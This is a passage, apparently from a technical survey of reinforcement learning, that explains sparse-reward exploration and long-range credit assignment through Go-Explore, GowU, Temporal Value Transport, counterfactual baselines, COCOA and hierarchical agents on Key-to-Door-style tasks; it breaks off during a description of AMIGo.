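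The other problem is derailment, in which an agent's random actions stop it from returning to a place it has already found. Suppose an agent knows the way through a 100-step combination lock, where one wrong action sends it back to the start, but acts at random on a tenth of its steps. Half of those random actions are wrong, so it makes a mistake on one step in 20. It gets through on about one attempt in 170 and needs about 3,400 steps on average instead of 100. A 200-step lock takes about 570,000 steps on average.

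With random actions on only 1% of its steps, the agent would get through the 100-step lock on 61% of attempts, but it would then hardly explore the place it had reached. Ideally, a policy would be confident in familiar states and random elsewhere, but neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. An entropy bonus doesn't solve this, because it adds randomness along the whole route.

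### The algorithm step by step

Go-Explore repeatedly chooses a stored place, returns the agent to it, explores from there, and stores any new places the agent finds.

An Atari game has too many different screens to store them all, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells. The 2019 version shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats screens that then look identical as one cell. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature*, instead adjust the picture size and brightness levels automatically during the search. They try out different settings on a sample of recent screens and give each setting the score

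H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target of one eighth of the sample size, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. A setting that spreads the screens perfectly evenly but produces twice as many cells as intended scores 0.71.

For each cell, the archive stores the actions that led there, a saved copy of the game, the score so far and the length of the route. If the agent reaches a cell again with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, the new entry replaces the old one.

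The choice of cells determines what counts as progress. Suppose the cells in the two-room key task recorded only the agent's square. Picking up the key scores nothing and takes an extra action, so the archive would keep the shorter route without the key and discard the route with it. If the cells also record whether the agent holds the key, picking it up creates a new cell, and the agent can start its next exploration already holding the key.

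In a preprint of the same study, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) give the rule for choosing a cell. Its probability is proportional to

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have visited the cell. A cell that 99 rounds have visited is a tenth as likely to be chosen as one with a count of zero. This closely resembles a count-based novelty bonus, but it decides where the agent starts instead of rewarding it for arriving. No cell's probability ever falls to zero, so the agent can always go back to an abandoned frontier.

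The original version of Go-Explore returns to a cell by loading the game state saved there. The agent doesn't have to retrace the route, so random actions can't keep it from getting there.

The agent then takes 100 random actions, repeating its previous action with a probability of 95% at each step. It therefore keeps going in one direction for about 20 steps at a time, much like the repeated random actions that Dabney and colleagues tested. The exploration phase uses no neural network in these experiments. The wandering is as undirected as epsilon-greedy's random steps, but the agent uses a record of visits to choose where to start.

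This phase produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds exactly as it did before. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to play from the screen while the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. It uses the backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a recorded route and trains it with PPO until it scores at least as well as the recording. The starting point then moves slightly earlier and training repeats, until the agent starts from the beginning. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, this worked in 40% of attempts with one recorded route and in all five attempts with ten.

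### The corridor, searched from the frontier

In the combination lock, progress depends heavily on where the agent starts each round. Suppose a simplified version of Go-Explore treats every square as a cell and takes one random action per round. If the agent always restarts from the furthest square it has reached, each action has a one-in-two chance of moving it one square further. A wrong action wastes only one step, because loading the saved state undoes it.

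| Where the agent explores from | Expected steps | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the start | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 | 2,046 | 2,097,150 | about 2.2 trillion |
| Any stored square, chosen at random | n(n + 1) | 110 | 420 | 1,640 |
| The furthest square, after walking back | n(n + 3)/2 | 65 | 230 | 860 |
| The furthest square, by loading a saved state | 2n | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The third row describes an agent that can't load saved states but can retrace a known route without mistakes. It has to walk back after every wrong action, but still needs only 230 steps for a 20-step lock. In all four rows, an agent at the frontier has the same 50% chance of taking the right action, so the rows differ in step count entirely because of how the agent gets there.

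In the earlier three-stage example, reaching the goal by luck took 8,000 episodes. An agent that restarts from the latest stage it has reached needs about 60 attempts, as many as if the designer had rewarded every stage. The designer doesn't have to choose any rewards, but the cells must record whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open.

Random exploration also needs a reasonable chance of reaching the next cell. If each cell in the lock covered ten squares, the agent would need ten correct actions in a row to reach a new one, and the 20-step lock would take 4,092 steps instead of 40.

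### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

Pitfall! is a harder test of exploration than Montezuma's Revenge. It has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many mistakes reduce the score, so ordinary agents learn to stand still or pace near the start. The table gives average scores from the 2020 preprint and the *Nature* paper. During the final test, the game repeated actions at random.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
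|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier agent | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge but no saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The version without game knowledge used 30 billion frames, compared with 1.97 billion for the RND agent that scored 8,152, so better exploration may not explain the whole difference. Its success on Pitfall! also depended on how it formed cells. The 2019 version, which used a fixed 11-by-8 picture, found about 22 rooms but no treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this was because many different places in the game look almost the same.

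When Go-Explore used game knowledge, its cells recorded the character's position and room, and in Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys it held. This knowledge would not have been enough for an ordinary novelty-seeking agent. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a count-based method that used the same information and scored only 12,240 in Montezuma's Revenge.

However, the version that scored 1.7 million also had a built-in preference for keys, according to the preprint. Among stored cells at the same position, the one with the most keys got an extra weight of 1, so a cell with an ordinary weight of 0.1 became 11 times as likely to be chosen. The algorithm also favoured cells in the highest level reached so far. The agent still found the keys by acting at random, but it often started out holding keys because the designers knew that keys mattered.

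Searching for high scores can also turn up bugs. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 exploration runs without game knowledge finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug that let the character stay in the treasure room and keep collecting gems. The researchers removed these routes before training the networks.

### A robot arm and a shelf

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that has to put an object on one of four shelves, two of which have latched doors. The robot is rewarded only when the object is on the correct shelf. PPO never received the reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of the 200 networks trained on those solutions learned to do the task reliably.

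The cells recorded the gripper's approximate position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the shelf, and how far any door and latch had moved. The designers had built in their knowledge of which stages mattered, though they did not reward the algorithm for reaching them. Given the same information, PPO with a count bonus still found no reward in two billion frames.

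In the preprint, Ecoffet and colleagues examine why the count bonus failed. The robot grasped the object at some point in all 20 runs they analysed. But in 18 of them, the count for grasping was at least ten times smaller than the count for touching, even though the grasping cells often gave some of the largest bonuses. The robot had discovered how to grasp and had a reason to repeat it, but couldn't do so reliably. The researchers see this as evidence of derailment. It fits that explanation, but grasping might also be hard to learn for reasons unrelated to random actions. Varying the amount of randomness would be a more direct test.

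### Resets, lucky routes and hand-made cells

Go-Explore can return to an earlier moment by loading a saved state, which a real robot can't do. Ecoffet and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that researchers already train most robots in simulators, where loading a saved state is possible. They see no reason to avoid resets during training if only the final policy has to cope with unpredictable events. They agree that some problems have to be learned without resets.

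For those problems, the *Nature* paper adds a version that returns to a cell by walking there. It trains a network that takes the current screen and a target cell as input. Reaching distant targets is hard to learn, so the agent follows the stored route one cell at a time, with a reward of 1 for each cell along the way and 3 for the last. If the agent gets stuck, the algorithm gradually makes its actions more random, so most of the randomness occurs where the agent needs it.

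This version also shows that random actions aren't the best way to explore once an agent has learned some skills. After returning, the agent acted at random in half of the rounds and used the network to head for new target cells in the other half. Both methods worked equally well at first, but the agent eventually discovered over four times as many cells with the network as with random actions.

Because the cells include the keys the character holds, "holding this key" can be part of a target the network pursues. It is then a subgoal in the sense used here, and an observer can find it in the program. But the algorithm mostly chooses targets where the agent has spent little time, so it may send the agent to get a key without representing that keys open doors.

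The version without saved states scored far above earlier agents, which shows that Go-Explore doesn't depend entirely on resets. But all tests of this version used game knowledge, so they don't show how well it would work without either saved states or game knowledge.

A second objection is that Go-Explore can save routes that work only by luck. For example, a robot may have to cross a busy road, with a bridge some distance away. If the simulator always moves the cars in the same way, Go-Explore will eventually find a way to cross between them. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive, but no policy could follow it safely in different traffic. Ecoffet and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest giving the second phase many recorded routes, including some that use the bridge. A version of Go-Explore that has to walk back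 to saved places through changing traffic would also be unlikely to rely on the road. They leave open how common such problems are in practice.

The hand-designed parts of the algorithm are harder to defend. Adjusting the picture size automatically worked across the Atari games, but Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that more complex environments may need learned cells. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) points out that Go-Explore has no general method for choosing where to return and relies on visit-count tables designed for each task. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) instead uses a large pretrained model to pick the most promising state.

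*TopoExplore* (2026) chooses cells by the shape of the explored region, looking for unvisited areas surrounded by visited cells. In 189 test worlds, it reached the goal after a median of 126,000 steps, compared with 186,000 for Go-Explore. It did not help in Pitfall!, and in Montezuma's Revenge it entered some rooms sooner but did not raise the score. A better rule for choosing cells therefore helps in some layouts, but the Atari results give little reason to expect a large improvement everywhere.

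### A tree search without cells

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, first published in March 2026, keep the saved states and random actions but do away with cells. Their method, GowU, short for Go-With-Uncertainty, runs many copies of the game at once. In Montezuma's Revenge, it uses four groups of 32 copies and works as follows:

1. Each copy picks a random action and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, with a 20% chance at each step of playing a freshly drawn random action instead.
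2. Copies in which the character dies restart from the group's winner. This is the surviving copy with the highest score or, if several are tied, the one whose screen has the highest RND prediction error and is therefore the least familiar.
3. If the character dies in every copy, each copy goes back one to three saved states.
4. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to its winner. A group whose best score is below the overall best moves to the overall winner instead.

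GowU uses RND's novelty measure without training a policy to seek novelty. It stores states in a tree and deletes branches that no current copy descends from. This saves memory, but a frontier can disappear once every copy has left it. The separate groups and the shared novelty measure make this less likely but, unlike a permanent archive, don't rule it out.

Mhammedi and Cohan use a branching maze to explain why copying survivors helps. At each junction, one path leads towards the goal and the other into a trap, where four of every six exits are dead ends. A single random walker passes D junctions with a probability of only 1 in 2ᴰ. In a population, half of the walkers on the right path enter a trap at each junction, but two thirds of those already in traps die, and copies of the survivors replace them. If a share x of the population is on the right path, the expected share after the next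 junction is

x′ = 3x / (2(1 + 2x))

The share starts at 1, falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and levels off at 1/4. A large enough population is therefore very unlikely to lose the path, and the total work grows only slightly faster than the depth of the maze. This example needs no novelty measure because wrong turns are soon fatal. In Montezuma's Revenge, a character can survive for a long time without making progress, and when the researchers chose winners at random among the survivors, GowU failed to finish the first level.

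Mhammedi and Cohan ran 100 exploration runs per game, with 400 million frames each for Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million for the other two games. They then trained networks on the recorded routes with a version of the backward algorithm.

| Game | GowU, exploration | GowU, trained network | Go-Explore without game knowledge | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 |
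| Pitfall! | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,954 | −3 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 |

GowU found better routes with much less exploration than Go-Explore, which explored for two billion frames per run. Training the networks to play reliably took another 15 to 20 billion frames, more than the exploration did. Go-Explore with game knowledge still scores about the same as GowU in Pitfall! and much higher in Montezuma's Revenge.

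Mhammedi and Cohan describe their Atari results as free of domain-specific knowledge, but they adjusted the setup for particular games. During exploration in Pitfall!, they switched off the 20-minute timer and treated any loss of points as a death. GowU explored while the game randomly repeated actions, whereas the original Go-Explore explored without these random repeats. But a saved state still preserves a lucky escape, so the busy-road problem remains.

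The researchers also tested GowU on simulated robots, using camera images as input. A robot hand had to hammer in a nail, open a door or move a ball, and a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. GowU found its first solution after an average of about 27,000 frames for the hammer, 270,000 each for the door and the ball, and 10 million for the maze. The trained networks succeeded in 95% to 100% of tests. For the hand, the exploration phase added a reward for first touching the hammer, door handle or ball, and treated losing contact as a death. The hand results therefore don't show that GowU could find the solutions from the final reward alone, although the networks trained only on that reward.

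In Montezuma's Revenge, GowU found a bug that gives points and uses up a key when the character jumps from a rope onto a certain platform. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent could have repeated this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan added a check that treats the trick as a death. Some of their best trained networks also used the reappearing key, but within the rules. They moved back and forth between the first room and the next until the key came back, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms.

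## Crediting a key picked up long before the reward in Key-to-Door

Novelty rewards and stored states help an agent reach a key, but an agent can pick up a key many times without learning to fetch it. In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) designed the Key-to-Door task to study this problem. The key gives no reward, the door it opens comes half a minute later, and the agent earns many unrelated rewards in between.

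### The three phases

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) give the exact layout in a preprint of the same study. The agent sees the world in first person and acts 15 times a second. Each episode has three phases, and the agent moves to the next one automatically:

1. For 5 seconds (75 steps), the agent is in a pair of three-by-three rooms joined by a short corridor. A key lies at a random spot. If the agent touches it, the key disappears and a black rectangle covers part of the view for a second.
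2. For 30 seconds (450 steps), the agent is in an open room of 11 by 11 squares. Each square except the starting one has a 30% chance of containing an apple, and each apple gives 5 points.
3. The agent faces a locked door in a corridor. If it has touched the key, it can walk through the door and collect 10 points. Otherwise it gets nothing.

An agent that collects every apple earns 180 points from them on average, so the door adds less than 6% to its score. In DoorKey, the agent's view shows what it is carrying, so value can spread back through the states in which it holds the key, whereas in Key-to-Door the agent has to remember the black rectangle.

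### Why lucky pickups teach so little

One cause is discounting. The agent reaches the door at least 450 steps after picking up the key, so at pickup the door's reward is worth at most 10 × γ⁴⁵⁰ points. The other is that the number of apples varies. With 120 squares and a 30% chance of an apple on each, the variance of the points from apples is 25 × 120 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 630, which is a standard deviation of about 25 points. The table compares the door's reward with this standard deviation, both discounted to the end of the first phase, assuming that the agent collects apples at a steady rate.

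| γ | Door's reward after discounting | Typical variation in apple income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.0000001 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 0.998 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 25 |

In Key-to-Door, discounting shrinks the door's reward faster than it shrinks the variation from the apples, even though researchers often use discounting to reduce noise. The variation is 2.5 times as large as the reward without discounting and more than 70 times as large with γ = 0.99.

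Hung and colleagues express the effect of the apples as a signal-to-noise ratio. Let Δθ be the change that a policy-gradient algorithm makes to the policy after one episode, because of what the agent did in the first phase. Without discounting,

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / (Var[apple income] × C + Var[Δθ without apples])

where C depends on the policy but not on the rewards. When the apple income varies a lot, doubling its variance halves the ratio. Averaging over twice as many episodes restores it.

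A simplified version of the task shows how much the noise from the apples can matter. The agent makes a single decision in the first phase, takes the key with probability p, and always opens the door if it has the key. The average update then favours taking the key by 10p(1 − p), while the apples add noise with a variance of 630p(1 − p). If p is 0.05, the average update is 0.475 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Nearly half of all updates therefore make the agent less likely to take the key. Even when the agent takes the key and opens the door, this happens about a third of the time, because it found few apples by chance. Updates must be averaged over about 150 episodes before the noise is as small as the average update. The real task is harder, because the agent takes 75 actions in the first phase and the same noise affects all of them.

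In the preprint, Hung and colleagues tested whether the learning problem came from the size of the total apple reward or from its variation between episodes. They trained an agent with γ = 0.998 on a version with exactly 36 apples in every episode, which gives the same average apple reward as the standard task. The large rewards slowed learning at first, while the agent was still learning to collect apples, but varying the number of apples impaired learning much more. In another test, they kept the average total apple reward at 36 points and raised the standard deviation from about 5 to about 19. The agent learned to fetch the key when the variation was small and did worse as it grew.

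### Remembering the key and crediting it

Hung and colleagues tested whether the agent fails because it can't remember picking up the key half a minute before the reward. They used a similar task that needs memory but no long-range credit assignment. The agent starts in front of a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then has to choose the same colour from four squares. It sees the first square without having to do anything, so it only has to learn what to do in the last few seconds.

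The Reconstructive Memory Agent (RMA) solved this task even with γ = 0.96. The RMA compresses each moment into a list of 200 numbers, from which it must be able to reconstruct the image, its last action and its last reward. It stores every list and can search them later. But it did not reliably pick up the key in Key-to-Door. An agent without this searchable memory learned Key-to-Door when the reward from apples varied little.

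Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define memory and credit assignment separately. A policy's memory length is how many recent observations its actions depend on. The credit assignment length is how many steps of reward one has to add up before the best action looks better than the others. For the decision to pick up the key, the sum has to extend to the door.

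Ni and colleagues built two mazes in which the agent walks down a long corridor and turns towards one of two goals at the end. A sign near the start shows which goal is correct, and the agent immediately loses points if it falls behind on the way down the corridor. The only difference is that the agent starts at the sign in the passive maze and one step past it in the active maze, where the benefit of stepping back to read it comes only at the end. The table gives the lengths that they estimate for an episode of T steps, and their results for agents that use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

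| Task | Memory the best policy needs | Credit assignment length | Result with a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive maze | T | 1 | solved up to 1,500 steps |
| Active maze | T | T | failed at 250 steps |
| Key-to-Door | short | T | mostly failed at 250 steps |

The best policy in Key-to-Door needs little memory because the agent should walk towards the door whether or not it has the key. The agent needs to remember the pickup only to predict the reward.

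The active maze is the most informative case. The agents explored with epsilon-greedy, so they could find the sign with one random step backwards. They also reached the end of the corridor, and the transformer's success in the passive maze shows that it could have remembered the sign. But the agents failed to learn that stepping back was worthwhile. Transformers did better than LSTMs, an older type of network with memory, when the credit assignment length was around 100, and adding layers helped at that range but not beyond it.

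These were small transformers trained with standard algorithms for at most 10 million steps, so the results don't show that larger ones would fail. The credit assignment length is also an incomplete measure of difficulty because, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores the variance of rewards along the way. It is the same whether every episode has 36 apples or the number varies, although Hung and colleagues found the task much harder to learn when the number varied.

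### Temporal Value Transport

Temporal Value Transport (TVT), the method that Hung and colleagues propose, uses the RMA's memory to assign credit. It works as follows:

1. The agent stores a compressed record of every moment, including the pickup.
2. At each later step, it compares a search vector with all the stored records and divides its attention among them, giving the most weight to the closest matches.
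3. At the door, the agent has to predict its future reward, which depends on whether it took the key. It therefore learns to retrieve records from the first phase.
4. When a retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm adds part of the value predicted at the door to the rewards of the remembered moments.
5. The policy then learns from these altered rewards in the usual way, with γ = 0.96.

For a remembered step t, the fourth step changes the reward to

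rₜ + α × wₜ × V

where wₜ is the share of attention on that step, V is the value predicted just after the retrieval, and α is 0.9. Suppose the agent predicts a value of 8 at the door and half of its attention is on the pickup. The pickup then receives 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 points, instead of the ten-millionth of a point left after ordinary discounting. If the agent arrives without the key, it learns to predict a value near zero, so there is little to send back. Only steps more than 25 steps in the past receive transported value, because ordinary discounting can handle shorter delays.

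TVT learned to fetch the key in the standard task, but the RMA without TVT and two agents with simpler memories did not learn to do so reliably. In the first phase, the return that TVT learned from had almost 100 times less variance than the undiscounted return for the same episodes. Giving the key a different colour from the door made no difference, so memory retrieval did not depend on the two looking alike.

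TVT can also pass value back in stages. In a longer task, the agent needs a key to open a door with a coloured square behind it, and later has to pick out the same colour for a reward. There are apples to collect after each of the first two stages. TVT solved this task reliably, while the other agents ignored the key and chose colours at chance level. TVT passed the value at the final choice back to when the agent saw the square, and from there to when it picked up the key.

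TVT can credit the wrong actions because it assumes that if a past moment is worth remembering, what the agent did then helped earn the reward. Suppose the door were sometimes unlocked from the start, and a sign in the first room showed when. The sign would help the agent predict its reward, so the agent would retrieve that memory at the door, and TVT would reward whatever the agent had been doing when it saw the sign. Hung and colleagues call the algorithm heuristic and found that it can do harm on tasks that don't need long-range credit. Adding TVT somewhat lowered the RMA's final performance on two of three such tasks.

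The transported value acts like a reward for picking up the key, without a designer having to add one. The trained agent would presumably still fetch the key if a wall replaced the door, so its fetching is not goal-directed. The reward for the pickup would fade only after further learning lowered the value predicted at the wall.

### Taking luck out of the return

A different approach is to consider what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) give the example of a girl who plays football badly but wins because of a strong teammate she has never met. An ordinary learning algorithm would reinforce all her mistakes. Once she knows how good the teammate was, she can account for that when judging her own play.

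Policy-gradient algorithms normally judge an action against a baseline, the return the agent predicted. Mesnard and colleagues also base this prediction on information from later in the episode, which they call Φ. The action then gets credit for

G − V(state, Φ)

where G is the return and V is the expected return given both the state and Φ.

They tested this on a version of Key-to-Door with ten apples and a door worth 1 point. In each episode, every apple is worth 1 point or every apple is worth 10. Suppose these are equally likely, and the agent always collects all the apples but takes the key half the time. Its ordinary baseline is then 55.5. If Φ contains the value of the apples, the baseline becomes 10.5 or 100.5.

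| Episode | Return | Credit with the ordinary baseline | Credit with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, 10-point apples | 101 | +45.5 | +0.5 |
| Key, 1-point apples | 11 | −44.5 | +0.5 |
| No key, 10-point apples | 100 | +44.5 | −0.5 |
| No key, 1-point apples | 10 | −45.5 | −0.5 |

Both methods give the key an average credit of +0.5. The ordinary baseline needs many episodes for the large numbers to cancel out, while Φ gives the correct credit in every episode.

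Φ must not reveal which action the agent took. If it included whether the door opened, the baseline would match the return in every row and the key would get no credit. To prevent this, Mesnard and colleagues train one network to extract Φ from the whole episode and another to predict the action from the state and Φ. They train the first network both to help predict the return and to make the second network's predictions no better than they would be from the state alone. If this training fully succeeds, the updates are still right on average, and the credit varies no more than it does with the ordinary baseline.

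In this high-variance task, the method learned to open the door quickly and consistently. A standard actor-critic agent with the ordinary baseline needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it. When every apple was worth 1 point, both solved the task perfectly, so the standard agent can learn to fetch the key, but it needs far more experience when the return depends mostly on luck. On a simpler problem with very little randomness, the method did worse than the standard one because Φ still contained some information about the action.

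### Would the reward have come without the key?

Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) credits an action separately for each reward instead of for the total. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, measure how much action a in state s contributed to a later reward u with the coefficient

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The numerator is the probability that the agent took the action, given that it later received the reward. The denominator is how often it takes that action overall. Suppose an agent takes the key in 20% of all episodes, but in every episode where it gets the treasure behind the door. For the treasure, the coefficient is then 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. If the agent also takes the key in 20% of the episodes where it gets a particular apple, the coefficient for that apple is 0. COCOA multiplies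 each reward by its coefficient, so the apple rewards contribute nothing, however much they vary.

COCOA builds on *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which instead measures how much an action contributed to reaching a later state. This fails when the state records whether the agent has the key. An agent that picks an apple while holding the key is in a state it could not have reached without taking the key, so taking the key gets credit for the apple too.

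Meulemans and colleagues tested these methods on a one-dimensional track where the agent can take the key only on its first step and the door is up to 100 steps away. At 100 steps, COCOA needed fewer episodes to learn to collect the treasure than any other method tested. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance grew, while the other methods got worse. A version of COCOA that identifies rewards only by their size did noticeably worse when some apples were worth as much as the treasure, but a version that learned to recognise the rewarding objects did not.

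*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists properties that credit should have and finds that COCOA correctly gives no credit to actions without an effect, but can also give none to actions that have one. This can happen once the agent takes the key in every episode. Both probabilities in the formula are then 1, so the coefficient is 0, even though the agent still needs the key to open the door. This doesn't harm learning, since the agent already takes the key every time, but it means that the coefficients don't explain why a trained agent succeeds.

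In *Look Back* (November 2026), Kim, Abbasov and colleagues train a model to predict how an observed episode would have changed if the agent had acted differently and all the random events had stayed the same. In the first row of the table above, the model would keep the ten 10-point apples, remove the key and predict a return of 100 instead of 101. The average return over several of these altered copies is the baseline for the original episode.

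An ordinary model of the world would have to predict the apples from scratch, whereas this one can copy them from the episode. Kim and colleagues found that models like this one are easier to learn and produce better policies when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment, as they are in Key-to-Door. The most direct way to train the model uses pairs of episodes with identical random events, which usually requires a simulator. Their alternative starts with an ordinary model that turns random noise into a prediction. The method infers which noise would reproduce the observed step, then reuses that noise with a different action.

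Another 2026 paper, *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models*, uses a row of squares with the key at the left end and the door at the right. This world is small enough to calculate the true value of every action exactly, so estimates of credit can be checked against those values.

### The key still has to be found

All these methods learn from past episodes. Hung and colleagues report that TVT's progress in Key-to-Door begins with a small fraction of episodes in which the agent picks up the key at random. Until one of these episodes ends with an open door, the agent has no reason to predict a reward there, and TVT has no value to send back. COCOA can't estimate what contributed to a treasure that the agent has never collected. Meulemans and colleagues expect sparse rewards to make COCOA's coefficients harder to learn, because it learns them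 only from the current policy's episodes and, in one version, only from the rewards in those episodes.

The key is easy to find in the test tasks. It lies in a pair of tiny rooms in the original task and is available on the first step in the one-dimensional version. This is a sensible way to study credit assignment separately from exploration, but the results provide little evidence about tasks like the 16×16 DoorKey grid, where the agent may rarely reach the key.

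In the simplified one-decision task, when the probability p of taking the key is small, the average update becomes as large as the noise after about 7.3/p episodes with the apples and 1/p without them. Perfect credit assignment would therefore make learning about seven times faster. But the agent would still wait 1/p episodes on average before first taking the key, and only better exploration can shorten that wait.

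## Subgoals and single distant goals

Another remedy for sparse rewards is to split the agent into two learners. The first chooses an intermediate target, such as the key, and the second receives a reward for reaching it. In an early version, designers supplied the targets, and later agents found their own. In one experiment, though, an agent did better when it aimed only for the final goal.

### One learner sets goals for another

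Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built a two-level agent called h-DQN and tested it on Montezuma's Revenge in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The upper learner, the meta-controller, receives the screen and picks an object for the character to reach, such as the key, a ladder or a door. The lower learner, the controller, receives the screen and a mask marking the object's position, and chooses the character's actions until the character reaches the object or the episode ends. The meta-controller then picks again.

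Both learners are DQNs, but they learn from different rewards. A separate part of the program, the critic, checks whether the character has reached the chosen object and rewards the controller if it has. The controller learns Q₁(s, a; g), the value of action a in state s when the goal is g, by moving it towards

r + γ × (highest Q₁ in the next state, for the same g)

where r is the critic's reward. The game's points go only to the meta-controller. It learns Q₂(s, g), the value of choosing goal g in state s, by moving it towards

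F + γ × (highest Q₂ in the state where the controller stopped)

where F is the number of points the agent scored while pursuing g. The whole pursuit counts as one step, however many actions it took.

This greatly reduces the delay before a reward. The key gives 100 points and the door 300. With γ = 0.99, choosing the key is worth 100 + 0.99 × 300 = 397 if the agent reaches it, then chooses a door and reaches that too. An ordinary DQN that opened the door 200 actions after getting the key would discount those 300 points to about 40.

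For the first 2.3 million training steps, the meta-controller chose objects at random while the controller learned to reach some of them. The two then learned together for another 2 million steps. The controller acts less randomly on the way to objects it reaches often, so it can walk reliably to a familiar ladder and still try random actions on the way to the key. This should reduce the derailment that Ecoffet and colleagues later described.

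The agent learned to reach the right-hand door and the middle ladder first, and the key and the bottom ladders later. It eventually scored around 400 points per episode, enough for collecting the key and opening one door. The best earlier agent that Kulkarni and colleagues cite averaged 4.16 points. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since agents using pseudo-counts scored far more in the same year.

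They also tested the idea, without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and a step right fails half the time and moves it left instead. The episode ends at the left end, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the right end and 0.01 otherwise. A random agent reaches the right end in one episode in 121. Plain Q-learning ended up with the 0.01 reward, while the two-level agent averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tries to go right until it reaches the right end would average about 0.21.

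### What the designers supplied

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote an object detector for this experiment and defined success as the character reaching the chosen object. The detector gave the agent a short list of objects that included every one it needed, although the researchers did not tell it that keys open doors or which object to choose first.

Suppose the list has eight objects, including the key and two doors, and the controller can reach all of them. There are 64 ways to choose two objects in a row, and two of these are the key followed by a door. A meta-controller that chooses at random would open a door about once in 32 attempts. Finding the right sequence of several hundred joystick movements by chance would take far longer.

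The controller's own search is shorter too. Suppose a designer marks every fifth square of the 20-step combination lock as a subgoal, and the agent can repeat each section without mistakes after completing it once. The agent then needs five right actions in a row, four separate times. As in the stage arithmetic for DoorKey, the difficulties add up instead of multiplying. The lock takes about 1,200 steps on average, including the walks back after mistakes, compared with 2,097,150 without the subgoals.

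In h-DQN, an observer can read the current subgoal directly from the program, but the choice of subgoal is not goal-directed. If a wall replaced both doors, the meta-controller would keep choosing the key until the key's Q-value fell. However, it would have only a few values to correct, and the controller would not have to relearn anything.

### Practising on self-chosen goals

The controller has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the state s and the goal g as inputs and gives the probability π(a|s, g) of each action a. If the agent practises many goals, the designer does not have to know in advance which ones matter.

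An untrained agent misses nearly every goal it aims for, so giving it many goals may not by itself make rewards less sparse. Hindsight experience replay (HER) addresses this by changing the goal after the episode. If an agent sets out for the key and ends up at the north wall, it has still found one way to reach the wall. HER therefore trains on the episode again as if the wall had been the goal, which gives the agent a success to learn from in every episode.

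*Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) tested whether an agent could learn useful behaviour this way without any reward from the task. The agent chose goals uniformly at random, or preferred either rarely visited places or goals whose success rate was close to a set target. In a small grid with a cliff, it found the best route slightly sooner than a DQN trained on the task's rewards. On a slippery grid, where only a third of moves go in the intended direction, it took two to three times as long as the DQN to reach a similar reward.

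The average success rate over all goals improved during training, but success at individual goals rose and fell sharply. This happened even in a deterministic task, so Åström and colleagues suspect forgetting or some other training instability. An agent trained this way might reach the key reliably at one point and fail to reach it later.

### A teacher that looks for the right difficulty

In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) train a second network, the teacher, to choose the agent's goals. The teacher sees the starting layout of a MiniGrid task and picks one square. The agent, called the student, succeeds if it changes what is on that square before the episode ends, for example by standing there, picking up a key there, or opening a door there. Picking up the key can therefore become a goal without anyone listing it as one.

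For reaching the teacher's goal, the student receives a reward that shrinks with time in the same way as MiniGrid's own, and it also receives the task's reward. The teacher receives

- +0.7 if the student needs at least t* steps to reach the goal
- −0.3 if the student needs fewer steps or never reaches it

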